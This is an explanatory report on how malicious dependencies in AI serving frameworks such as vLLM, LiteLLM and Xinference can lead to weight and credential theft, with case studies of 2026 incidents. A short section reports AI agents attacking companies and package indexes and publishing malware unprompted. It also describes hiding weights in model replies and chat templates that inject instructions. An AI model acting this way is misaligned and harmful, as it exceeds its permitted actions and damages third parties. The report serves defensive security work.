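# Malicious dependencies in model serving frameworks and the theft of model weights

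## What are serving frameworks, dependencies and weight theft?

A serving framework is software that loads a trained AI model and uses it to answer requests. The widely used ones are mostly open source and depend on a lot of code written by others. Running vLLM, one of the most popular, requires installing more than a hundred packages. Many of them run inside the same programs that hold the model. If one contains malicious code, whoever wrote it may be able to copy the model and send it elsewhere.

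### Weights, their size and their value

The thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), supplied much of the vocabulary for this subject and uses "weights" to mean all of a model's learned parameters. They are stored on disk as very large files of numbers, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model.

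How large depends on the number of parameters and on how precisely the developer stores each one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models without exposing them to the cloud operator, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. Take one trillion. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so the total is

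10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2 terabytes.

Operators often round the numbers to 8 bits for serving, which shrinks the same model to 1 terabyte. Rounding to 4 bits would halve that again. A small model of 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits and fits on a memory stick.

The size of a model's weights helps the defender, because a terabyte has to be sent over a network or carried out on a drive, and somebody may notice. By contrast, RAND points out that the architecture, the plan of how the model's layers fit together, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

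Model weights are attractive to thieves because they are expensive to produce. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding the research that came first. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only the computing power to run it, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The owner then cannot monitor or restrict what the stolen model does. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in memory, stresses the commercial loss, since a competitor could fine-tune the copy or sell access to it at almost no extra cost.

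None of this applies to a model whose weights anyone can download. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis, because guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. Much of what people run on vLLM is public, so plenty of servers hold no weights worth stealing, though they may well hold keys and customers' data. However, a company that fine-tunes a public model on its own records ends up with private weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat that company as the model's owner.

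RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of model weights that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. No one has reported that a malicious package was involved in either leak.

### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a user types "Which river runs through Lisbon?" into a chat window. A web server inside the framework receives the text, checks that the request is well formed and passes it to the tokenizer. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, roughly four for every three English words, and replaces each token with a number.

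The numbers then go to the scheduler. GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic, work most efficiently on many requests at once, so the scheduler selects which waiting requests join the next batch. It also tracks how much GPU memory each conversation is using.

The batch goes to the GPU workers, the separate processes that hold the weights. There is usually one worker per GPU. A 1-terabyte model would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice more, because the conversations also take up memory. Each worker therefore holds a slice of the model.

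The workers answer in two phases, which Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe in some detail. In prefill, the model reads the whole question in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and this is slower; prefill typically gets through three to ten times as many tokens per second. Every decode step ends with a score *z* for each token in the vocabulary, and the framework converts the scores into probabilities:

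p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature. When *T* is near zero, the framework almost always picks the top-scoring token; a higher value makes the other tokens more likely. The framework draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. It then converts the token numbers back into words, and the web server sends "The Tagus" to the user.

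The framework copies the weights from the host machine's memory into GPU memory once, at startup, and they stay there for as long as the service runs. Jain and colleagues note that the GPUs read the weights on every pass and never change them. An owner can encrypt the files on disk and on the network, but the GPUs compute with the unencrypted values. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not yet fast enough for models of this size. So a working model server has a decrypted copy of the weights somewhere in its memory.

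Some owners put that copy inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operator and operating system cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded there, so the owner can release the decryption key only to software they approve.

### Frameworks and gateways

vLLM began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a common default for serving large language models on data-centre GPUs. When Jain and colleagues wanted to test their defence on a realistic serving stack, they built it into vLLM and PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath. SGLang does much the same job. Its particular strength is reusing work across requests that begin with the same text, which suits agents that send a long set of instructions again and again.

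NVIDIA Triton is older and more general. Companies use it to serve image, speech and recommendation models as well as language models, and it runs each kind through a plug-in called a backend. Xinference lets users launch many kinds of open models on their own machines through a single interface. Both can use vLLM to run models, in which case the operator has installed two frameworks and the dependencies of both.

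A gateway differs from a serving framework, though news reports tend to lump the two together. LiteLLM, the best-known gateway, accepts requests in one format and forwards each to whichever outside provider or in-house server the operator has chosen. It keeps the access keys for all of them but does not need to hold any model weights. An attacker who breaks into a gateway can steal keys and use them to run a model, sometimes at ruinous expense to the owner, but does not get a copy of the model.

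### Dependencies, package indexes and container images

A dependency is a package that other software needs in order to run. vLLM uses a package called FastAPI instead of its own web server code, so FastAPI is a direct dependency of vLLM. FastAPI relies on Starlette, which relies on AnyIO, so Starlette and AnyIO are transitive dependencies of vLLM. AnyIO runs on the server even if the engineer who installed vLLM has never heard of it.

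In the releases of late 2025, vLLM's published requirements for a server with NVIDIA GPUs listed a little over fifty packages directly. Some are obvious, such as PyTorch and the tokenizer libraries. Others support features that a given operator may never use, such as an image-processing library for models that accept pictures, several competing packages for forcing output into a fixed format, and the client library for OpenAI's commercial service. PyTorch alone pulls in more than a dozen more NVIDIA packages. With all the transitive dependencies, the total passes a hundred, though the exact number changes between releases. RAND warned in 2024 that core machine-learning software such as PyTorch and CUDA (NVIDIA's programming layer for its GPUs) can have sprawling dependencies or be too flexible to secure reliably.

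Most of these packages come from a package index, a public catalogue from which an installer downloads software by name. Python's index is PyPI, where anyone can open an account and publish a package under an unused name. Many requirements set a minimum version but no maximum, so the installer usually picks the newest release that fits. As a result, two engineers who run the same command a week apart can end up with different code.

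Large operators usually build one container image and copy it to every server, rather than installing packages on each one. The image contains the framework, its Python packages and the operating-system libraries they need. The weights are usually not in the image; the server fetches them when it starts. The image's contents are fixed when it is built, so a malicious release that appears on PyPI later does not affect it. But if the build installs a malicious release, every server that starts from that image runs it.

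### Copying weights, imitating a model and taking users' data

Weight theft in the strict sense means that the attacker obtains the model's numbers, and with them the same model and all its capabilities. The attacker generally needs access to a system that holds the weights, and code inside the serving framework is one way to get it. Copying the weights out is called exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to somewhere the attacker controls.

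Distillation doesn't need such access. The imitator sends a model many questions through the ordinary paid interface and trains a new model on the answers. The new model behaves roughly like the original but has different weights. In model extraction, a rarer technique, the attacker tries to calculate the original model's weights from its answers. Researchers have recovered one component of several OpenAI models this way, but experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how far the technique could go, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Capping the number of queries per account gives some protection against both techniques but none against a malicious package on the server, which doesn't need to query the model.

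Weight theft can look like distillation from the outside. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. Someone collecting those replies would look like they were distilling the model, but they would be receiving the original weights piece by piece.

The remaining target is users' data, meaning the questions people send and the answers they get back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the secrecy of this data and the secrecy of the model as independent goals, and a system can protect either one without the other. A server running a public model has no secret weights, for example, but it may be handling medical records. Readers of reports on the malicious releases of 2026 therefore can't conclude that attackers could have reached a model just because an AI company's package was compromised.

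### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report grades the protection of weights by the attackers it can probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional attackers making moderate or untargeted efforts. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND said at the time that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states.

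RAND's five security levels still stand, with only small changes in a June 2024 revision. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND report, adds five parallel levels for the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a conversation, and renames the original levels "weight security levels", WSL1 to WSL5. More detailed standards may be coming. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of its July workshop on data-centre security. The SL5 Task Force, a separate non-profit, has published a first draft of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft requires the weights to stay on a network with no outside connection and allows only tested, signed code near them. It covers training and a lab's internal use of its models,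 but not serving them to the public.

The leading companies are some way below it. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story.

RAND's benchmarks also begin to restrict dependencies tightly at level 3. Code that handles the weights should use as little outside code as possible, and only code that is well established and highly trusted. Level 4 adds strict build provenance for all software, meaning a signed record of which source and which build system produced each package. At level 5, the organisation writes the software itself or gets it from an extremely reliable supplier. A default installation of vLLM, with a hundred or so packages from a public index, is hard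 to reconcile even with the level 3 wording.

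## How does malicious code get into a serving framework?

An attacker can usually get code into a model server without breaking into it, by changing what the operator's build process downloads from outside and installs. The attacker can steal a maintainer's credentials, compromise a project's release pipeline, exploit the way an installer searches for packages, publish a package under a misleading name, or tamper with the build's tools or base image. Model files are another route, because some of them run code when a server loads them.

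A Python package can run code at several points. If it arrives as source code, its build script runs during installation. It can also add a startup hook, a file that runs code every time Python starts, even if no program imports the package. Otherwise, the code runs when a program imports the package, and a vLLM server imports many of its dependencies at startup.

### Stolen credentials and hijacked pipelines

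A maintainer publishes a release on PyPI using a token, which works like a password. PyPI checks the token but doesn't review the code before it goes live. Anyone with the token can therefore publish under the project's name, and any build that requests the newest version will install that release. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), attackers published malicious releases of LiteLLM in March using a token exposed through a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malware then collected more credentials from the machines that installed it, and stolen credentials can enable further thefts.

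Some projects require a second person to approve each release, but this only helps if the attacker can't also give that approval. In October 2026, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to push malicious LiteLLM packages and to approve them, as Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*. Until recently, a stolen token also let an attacker add files to releases that were years old, but PyPI now refuses new files for any release older than 14 days. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted in Willison (2026), knew of no one who had exploited the old behavior and thought attackers hadn't noticed it.

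Many projects now publish through a release pipeline instead of from a maintainer's laptop. The pipeline is a series of automated jobs that build the package from the public source code and upload it. Users trust that the package matches the source they can read. In December 2024, that trust was misplaced for Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library. PyPI (2024) found that attackers had compromised the project's automated workflows on GitHub and then its PyPI token, affecting four versions.

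Pipelines are exposed to strangers almost by design. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project through a pull request, and some projects run automated jobs on a proposal before a maintainer has read it. In the Xinference compromise of April 2026, which OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026) records, a malicious pull request took secrets from the build machine before three bad releases appeared. (OSV is a public database of flaws and malicious packages in open-source software.)

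A hijacked pipeline can be harder to detect than a stolen token because the package it produces has a genuine signature. Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, relays the maintainers' account of the October attack, in which the attacker pointed LiteLLM's official pipeline at a look-alike repository and the pipeline built, signed and published the code there. The signature correctly identified the build system even though the source code came from the wrong repository.

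### Look-alike names

An attacker can rely on people mistyping a package's name. OffSeq's *Malicious code in tlask (PyPI)* describes a 2026 package that imitated Flask, a common web library, and stole credentials from anyone who installed it by mistake.

Developers can install a malicious package by guessing a library's package name, as well as by mistyping it. FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines that vLLM uses, publishes its main package as flashinfer-python, and its *Installation* page warns that the name is not flashinfer. In July 2024, OSV's *MAL-2024-12273* (2024) listed a PyPI package called flashinfer that sent basic details of the host machine to its author and did nothing else. The entry classes the package as a probable penetration test (an authorised or exploratory security exercise) with limited risk.

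Typosquatting, which relies on someone misspelling a package's name, is probably less effective against a serving framework than against the engineers who work on one. vLLM's maintainers write each dependency's name once, in a file that many people read and every build reuses, so a misspelling would have to go unnoticed there. When an engineer adds a package by hand, there is no shared file to help catch a misspelling.

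### Build tools and base images

The programs that build a container image often have more access than the programs included in it. An installer or compiler can read and change every file in the build, and a scanner may run in an environment that holds the project's publishing tokens. *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (G DATA, 2026) describes how attackers used updates to Trivy, a security scanner, to get malicious code into LiteLLM.

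A Dockerfile, the recipe for a container image, usually starts by naming an existing image to build on, such as NVIDIA's image with CUDA already installed or the vLLM project's own. The new image includes everything in that base image. A label such as "latest" can also point to different images on different days. According to Arghire, the attackers in October distributed malicious LiteLLM through Docker as well as PyPI. A team that built on the bad image would have received the code without installing any packages itself.

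### Dependency confusion

Many projects keep some packages on their own index and take the rest from PyPI. In a dependency confusion attack, the attacker registers the name of a private package on PyPI, if nobody else has, and uploads a different package under it. This doesn't require a stolen secret or a spelling mistake. If the installer searches both indexes, its search rule determines whether it installs the attacker's package.

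vLLM's Dockerfile uses an installer called uv, made by the company Astral. Astral's *Package indexes* page sets out three rules. Let V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ be the sets of versions that each index offers, in the order in which uv searches them, and let R be the set of versions that satisfy the request. Roughly, uv then installs:

- first-index (the default): max(Vₖ ∩ R), where k is the first index that has the package at all;
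- unsafe-first-match: max(Vₖ ∩ R), where k is the first index with a version that satisfies the request;
- unsafe-best-match: max((V₁ ∪ V₂ ∪ … ∪ Vₙ) ∩ R).

Suppose a private index offers version 1.4 of a package, an attacker uploads version 9.0 to PyPI, and the build requires version 1.0 or later. The first two rules select 1.4 because uv searches PyPI last by default. The third rule selects 9.0 because it takes the highest version from any index.

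Astral put "unsafe" in the setting's name and warns in its documentation that using it exposes users to dependency confusion. Astral offers the setting because pip, Python's older standard installer, behaves in much the same way, and many projects depend on that behavior. For example, a second index may hold an outdated copy of a common package. By default, uv would stop at that copy, and the installation could fail. An engineer might then switch to the unsafe setting, which pools the indexes so that uv can find the newer version on PyPI.

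### The flaw in vLLM's Dockerfile

CVE-2026-54232 is a dependency confusion flaw in vLLM, made public on 22 June 2026. It involves the package flashinfer-jit-cache, which speeds up startup by supplying precompiled GPU routines, so a server doesn't have to compile or download them when it first needs them. FlashInfer treats the package as optional.

OSV's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026) describes three conditions that together made the attack possible. The Dockerfile installed the package from FlashInfer's own index but left PyPI in the search. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI. The Dockerfile also set uv to use unsafe-best-match everywhere. A version of the Dockerfile in a vLLM forum thread, *How to build vllm docker image for different CUDA version*, sets this option in an environment variable near the top, so it applies to the install steps that follow. Changing any one of the three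 conditions would have prevented the attack. Under uv's default rule, for example, the search would have ended at FlashInfer's index.

According to the advisory, the attacker would have had to register the name and upload version 0.6.11.post2, a small re-release that ranks just above 0.6.11. The Dockerfile presumably asked for exactly 0.6.11.post2, in which case FlashInfer's index would have offered a package with the same number. The advisory does not explain why uv would have chosen the attacker's copy. If the Dockerfile had accepted any newer version, the attacker could simply have used a higher number. With an exact version the outcome is less clear, so the attack may have been harder than the advisory implies.

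If uv did take the wrong copy, the attacker's code would have run as root, the account with full control of a system. Docker runs build commands as root unless the Dockerfile specifies another user. The package could have executed its code during installation or when a later step started Python. It would have had root access only inside the build container, not on the host machine, but it could still have changed any file that goes into the image, including vLLM's own code. Uninstalling the package afterwards would not undo those changes.

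Every server started from the finished image would run the altered files, without another download from PyPI or further action by the attacker. Any image that another team built on top of it would also contain those files. The advisory's phrase "a backdoor in every resulting image" refers to this, and it applies only to builds that installed the malicious package. An image built before the attacker's upload would be clean, even though its Dockerfile had the flaw.

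The advisory lists all user prompts, API credentials and model data as exposed in production, but does not define "model data". The container image does not usually include the weights, but the altered code would already be running in the server's container when the server fetched them.

The catalogue record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-54232* (2026), rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54232* page gives it a preliminary 5.7, because Red Hat judged the attack to be complex and to require high privileges. Red Hat also points out that nobody could use the flaw against a vLLM server that was already running. The lower score seems the better guide to how likely an attack was, but a successful one could still have had serious consequences.

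There is no public evidence that anyone exploited it. In the MITRE record, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from 23 June, one day after publication, and cannot rule out anything that came to light later. Red Hat put some of its images under review because they include flashinfer-jit-cache, and reported no evidence that any image it had shipped was compromised. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, labels a link in *CVE-2026-54232 Detail* (2026) "Exploit", but the label describes the linked advisory and does not record an attack.

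Somebody did register the name, however. PyPI's *flashinfer-jit-cache* page shows a single release, version 0.1.0, with a 1.5-kilobyte file and the description "sec-test". It looks like a security researcher's test, although the page does not identify the uploader. The version number is so low that even unsafe-best-match would have selected FlashInfer's package instead. PyPI has since quarantined the project, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* page says an index must not offer a quarantined project's files for download.

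The quarantine seems to have prompted the fix, or at least hurried it. vLLM corrected the Dockerfile in version 0.22.1. The release notes, copied in NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.22.1*, list the change among repairs to broken image builds. According to the notes, vLLM stopped installing the package through an extra index "while it is quarantined on PyPI". If a quarantine on PyPI could break the build, the build must have been looking up that package name on PyPI, as the advisory said. An operator who read only the release notes would probably not have realized that the update closed a security hole.

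FlashInfer now tells users to install the package from its own index alone. vLLM has a separate command for downloading the compiled routines, but its pip instructions still have pip search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI. This is reasonably safe as long as the PyTorch project controls the PyPI names of the packages it publishes on its own index.

### The torchtriton precedent

PyTorch suffered an actual attack of this kind in December 2022. Its nightly builds, the test versions released every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and people who installed the nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December got this package instead. PyTorch learned of the attack on 30 December and told users to uninstall at once. The stable releases were unaffected.

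The malicious program ran when a user's code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected the machine's name, the user's name and the environment variables, where many people keep access keys. It also read the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, and sent everything to the attacker. It could not take model weights directly because it skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, and even a small model's files are many thousands of times larger. However, a stolen SSH key might have given the attacker access to a server that held weights. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, notes that the package's creator later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

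Both cases happened because a machine-learning project hosted a package on its own index without registering its name on PyPI, and the installer searched both indexes. PyTorch explained at the time that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes, while Astral describes pip as roughly pooling the versions from all indexes and picking the best. Under either explanation, pip can install the attacker's copy.

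The torchtriton attack reached individual machines, mostly those of developers and researchers who wanted the newest PyTorch, whereas an attack via vLLM's Dockerfile would have reached production servers through an image that operators trust and copy.

vLLM's maintainers also had a protection that PyTorch's users lacked. The same Astral page names torchtriton as an example of what uv's default rule is meant to prevent, and vLLM's Dockerfile switched that rule off. There was a second lesson available from 2022. PyTorch renamed its dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody else could claim the new name. Doing the same for flashinfer-jit-cache would have taken a few minutes.

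### Model files that run code

A server also loads the files that make up the model, and some of these can contain instructions as well as numbers. The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding the saved object, and a step can make Python call any function named in the file. This lets pickle save almost any kind of object, but it also lets whoever writes the file choose a function that has nothing to do with the model, which Python will call while loading the file. Python's documentation warns against opening pickles from untrusted sources.

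PyTorch's traditional model files contain a pickle. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default allows only a short list of harmless functions to run when it opens one. This restriction was optional in earlier versions, and in April 2025 researchers disclosed a way around it in those versions (CVE-2025-32434). Before version 0.7.0, vLLM opened such files with the restriction off (CVE-2025-24357).

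Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing company Hugging Face introduced in 2022, stores weights without the executable instructions that the older format can contain. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers. A loader reads the list and copies the bytes. A badly written loader could still mishandle a malformed header, but the format cannot specify a function call. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that led to code execution. vLLM looks for safetensors files first and by default falls back to the older format if a model has none.

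Safetensors covers only the weights, however, and a model repository usually contains other files too. A model with an unusual architecture may come with its own Python code, which vLLM will download and run if the operator turns on the trust_remote_code option. The code then has the same access as the rest of the server. The publisher can change the code after the operator has reviewed it, and a server that fetches the newest copy will run the new version. In a harmless example from the release notes for vLLM 0.22.1, the publisher of HyperCLOVAX removed the custom code from the model's repository, and vLLM could not load the model until vLLM's maintainers adapted (NewReleases). Before version 0.11.1, one component of vLLM ran code from a model's repository even when the operator had left the option off (CVE-2025-66448).

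Chat templates are a smaller opening. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, packs the weights and the model's settings into one file. The settings usually include a chat template, a short program that arranges the user's messages into the layout the model was trained on. In 2024 a researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, placed no limits on what a template could do, so a malicious one could run any code on the machine (CVE-2024-34359). The library now runs templates in a sandbox that cuts them off from the rest of Python. A sandboxed template can't read the weights, but it still produces part of the model's input, and a malicious author could use it to insert instructions into every conversation.

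Model files are probably a less important route to weight theft than packages. A company that serves a model it trained itself also made the model's files, so it faces little risk from a malicious pickle file. The risk arises when a server with private weights also loads a model or code from outside, such as a small public model that speeds up the large one, or the custom code that a company keeps when it fine-tunes a public model on its own records.

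### Malicious code from AI agents

At least one malicious package has come from an AI agent. G DATA mentions a case in which Anthropic's AI attacked companies without being told to and uploaded a package to PyPI that infected 15 systems in under an hour. Willison notes a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the Ruby package index, in May.

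## What did the malicious releases of 2026 steal?

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October 2026, and of Xinference in April. In all three attacks, the code collected credentials, meaning passwords, access keys and the tokens programs use to log in to other services. Nobody has publicly reported that any of the attacks took model weights.

### LiteLLM in March: a publishing token stolen through a scanner

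The March attack began with Trivy, the security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, had replaced its credentials after an earlier break-in but missed some, so the attackers kept their access. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of Trivy (The Hacker News, 2026). They also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in automated pipelines. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, and anyone with enough access to the repository can point it to a different version. A project that requested an older version of the component by its tag would probably have received the malicious code.

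The scanner ran in LiteLLM's pipeline with access to the pipeline's secrets, including the token for publishing on PyPI. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes how the attackers copied that token. They used it on 24 March to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Researchers attribute the campaign to TeamPCP. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) notes that the group had done the same with Trivy, quietly stealing credentials and then using them to publish malicious software.

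Early accounts disagreed about how the attackers published the malicious packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) concluded that they bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly, whereas the threat-intelligence firm CloudSEK wrote that the compromised build had published them. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News that it had described how the attackers got the token and LiteLLM had described how they used it. A direct upload would explain why LiteLLM found no malicious code in its public GitHub repository, where users who checked the source before installing the package would have seen nothing wrong.

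HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found the malicious code in the gateway's server module in both 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The code ran when a program imported that module, so someone who used LiteLLM only as a library, without the gateway, might never have triggered it in 1.82.7. Version 1.82.8 added a startup hook that ran the code when any Python program started in the same environment.

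Once running, the code searched for environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, and tokens for Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers across their servers. Unit 42, a security research team cited by The Hacker News, found that it also read the variables that usually hold OpenAI and Anthropic access keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own. According to Hudson Rock, it also tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor.

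A bug in the attackers' code exposed the attack. The startup hook launched another Python process, which triggered the hook again, and this repeated until the machine ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this froze the computer of a developer named McMahon, who traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package and published the finding. Within an hour, the news had spread to Reddit and Hacker News.

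### How long the March releases were online

LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and many news reports repeat that figure. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. LiteLLM also tells users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC as suspect, a cautious limit for people checking their own records. Some accounts imply more than five hours of availability because of that limit, but it doesn't mean that PyPI was still offering the packages at 16:00.

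The 40 minutes and the two and a half hours are harder to reconcile, but PyPI's figure is probably the right one. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM, in any version, about 1,700 times a minute. The two durations imply very different rates:

119,000 downloads ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

119,000 downloads ÷ 40 minutes ≈ 3,000 a minute

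The lower rate is a little under half of normal traffic, which is plausible, since many users request a specific version and would not have received the new ones. The higher rate is well above the normal rate for all versions together. Traffic varies through the week, and automated scanners download every new release, so this is only a rough check. However, PyPI also says that the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. If so, the packages were online for longer than LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes. LiteLLM published that figure within days of the attack, while it was still investigating.

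According to LiteLLM, users of its official Docker image were not affected because that image pins its dependencies to fixed versions. People who built their own images that day without specifying a version could well have received the malicious code. So could people who never chose to install LiteLLM, since several agent frameworks and similar tools install it as a dependency.

### What the March attackers took

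In August, Hudson Rock published an analysis of the stolen data, a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 captures from pipeline machines to 2,488 company domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco, Siemens and Amazon Web Services. Each capture recorded the settings and secrets on a machine while it ran a job. CloudSEK analysed its own copy of the data and counted more than 2,500 organisations.

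A company appears in the data if its secrets left one of its machines, whether or not anyone later used them, so The Hacker News cautions against reading these totals as a count of victims. The headlines also overstate the link to LiteLLM. The archive contains over three times as many files as there were downloads of the malicious versions. Some of the difference may be due to the startup hook, which could have sent data repeatedly from one machine, but the compromised Trivy scanner was also stealing from pipelines. Hudson Rock elsewhere calls the archive "LiteLLM/Trivy data", and some of the organisations in it may never have installed LiteLLM.

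Only about 27 per cent of the files have a known owner, so nobody can warn the people the rest belong to. GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM Hack* (2026) explains that many of these contain working passwords and keys but no company name, email address or internal hostname.

The confirmed harm is narrower. The Hacker News lists three cases:

- Checkmarx, a security company, said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy compromise to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files.
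- Mercor, an AI training-data company, said that the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity.
- CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission account on Amazon's cloud. They took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data.

Only Mercor traced its losses to LiteLLM. More cases may follow, because a stolen key works until somebody cancels it. The FBI warned in July that criminals were likely to use these credentials long after the theft. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the exposed keys in August and found that they still worked, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them. Australian police have since charged two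 men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### Xinference in April: a serving framework

On 22 April, after a malicious pull request had exposed the project's build secrets, attackers published three malicious versions of Xinference (2.6.0 to 2.6.2). The malicious code ran whenever a program imported the package, which a Xinference server does every time it starts. The published list of targets again contained only credentials. TeamPCP was suspected but denied responsibility, and no archive of stolen data comparable to the one from March has become public.

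Of the three attacks, this one came closest to model weights, because Xinference, unlike a gateway, loads models itself. A Xinference server has to read the weights to work, so an attacker whose code runs inside it does not have to steal a key and look for them elsewhere.

The attackers went after credentials even there. They may have reused a general-purpose stealer without considering what kind of machine it would run on. Another possible reason is that most Xinference servers run open models, so there was usually no private model to steal. Servers with privately fine-tuned models would have been exceptions, but an attacker could not easily have known in advance which servers those were.

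### LiteLLM in October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. Their *Security Townhall Updates* describes separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, and a move from the kind of token the attackers had stolen to short-lived credentials. The October attacker did not need such a token, because the official pipeline published the malicious release.

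LiteLLM later found that several updates it posted during the investigation were partly wrong. The final account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), begins on 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool that let AI agents propose code changes. According to GitGuardian, the team removed the file about three hours later. The team also noted that it needed to revoke the exposed keys, but never revoked the master key.

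On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the tool. The tool needed a GitHub token to do its job, and the one it held belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation and had unrestricted permissions. The attacker didn't have to complete the second login step, because the owner had already done so before GitHub issued the token.

The attacker then added code to LiteLLM's internal repositories to steal any secrets that the repositories' automated jobs could read. This produced similar GitHub tokens from two engineers and tokens for several other internal systems. Wang writes that the attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to the services that run AI models.

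Next the attacker tried to make the pipeline build its package from a different, malicious repository. The change needed an approval the attacker couldn't get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to allow more frequent releases, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

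The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the device rule anyway, and suggests that the attacker used separate identities to make the activity look more normal. This seems right. The relaxed rule made the attack easier, but the decisive mistakes were leaving the key active and giving an experimental tool the owner's full permissions.

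The malicious release reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had stopped offering it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because the team had to wake the people with access to the image registry. During that time, the labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to infected images, according to the German report *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). The official image, which had protected its users in March, therefore carried the malware in October. LiteLLM says customers on its private enterprise release were unaffected.

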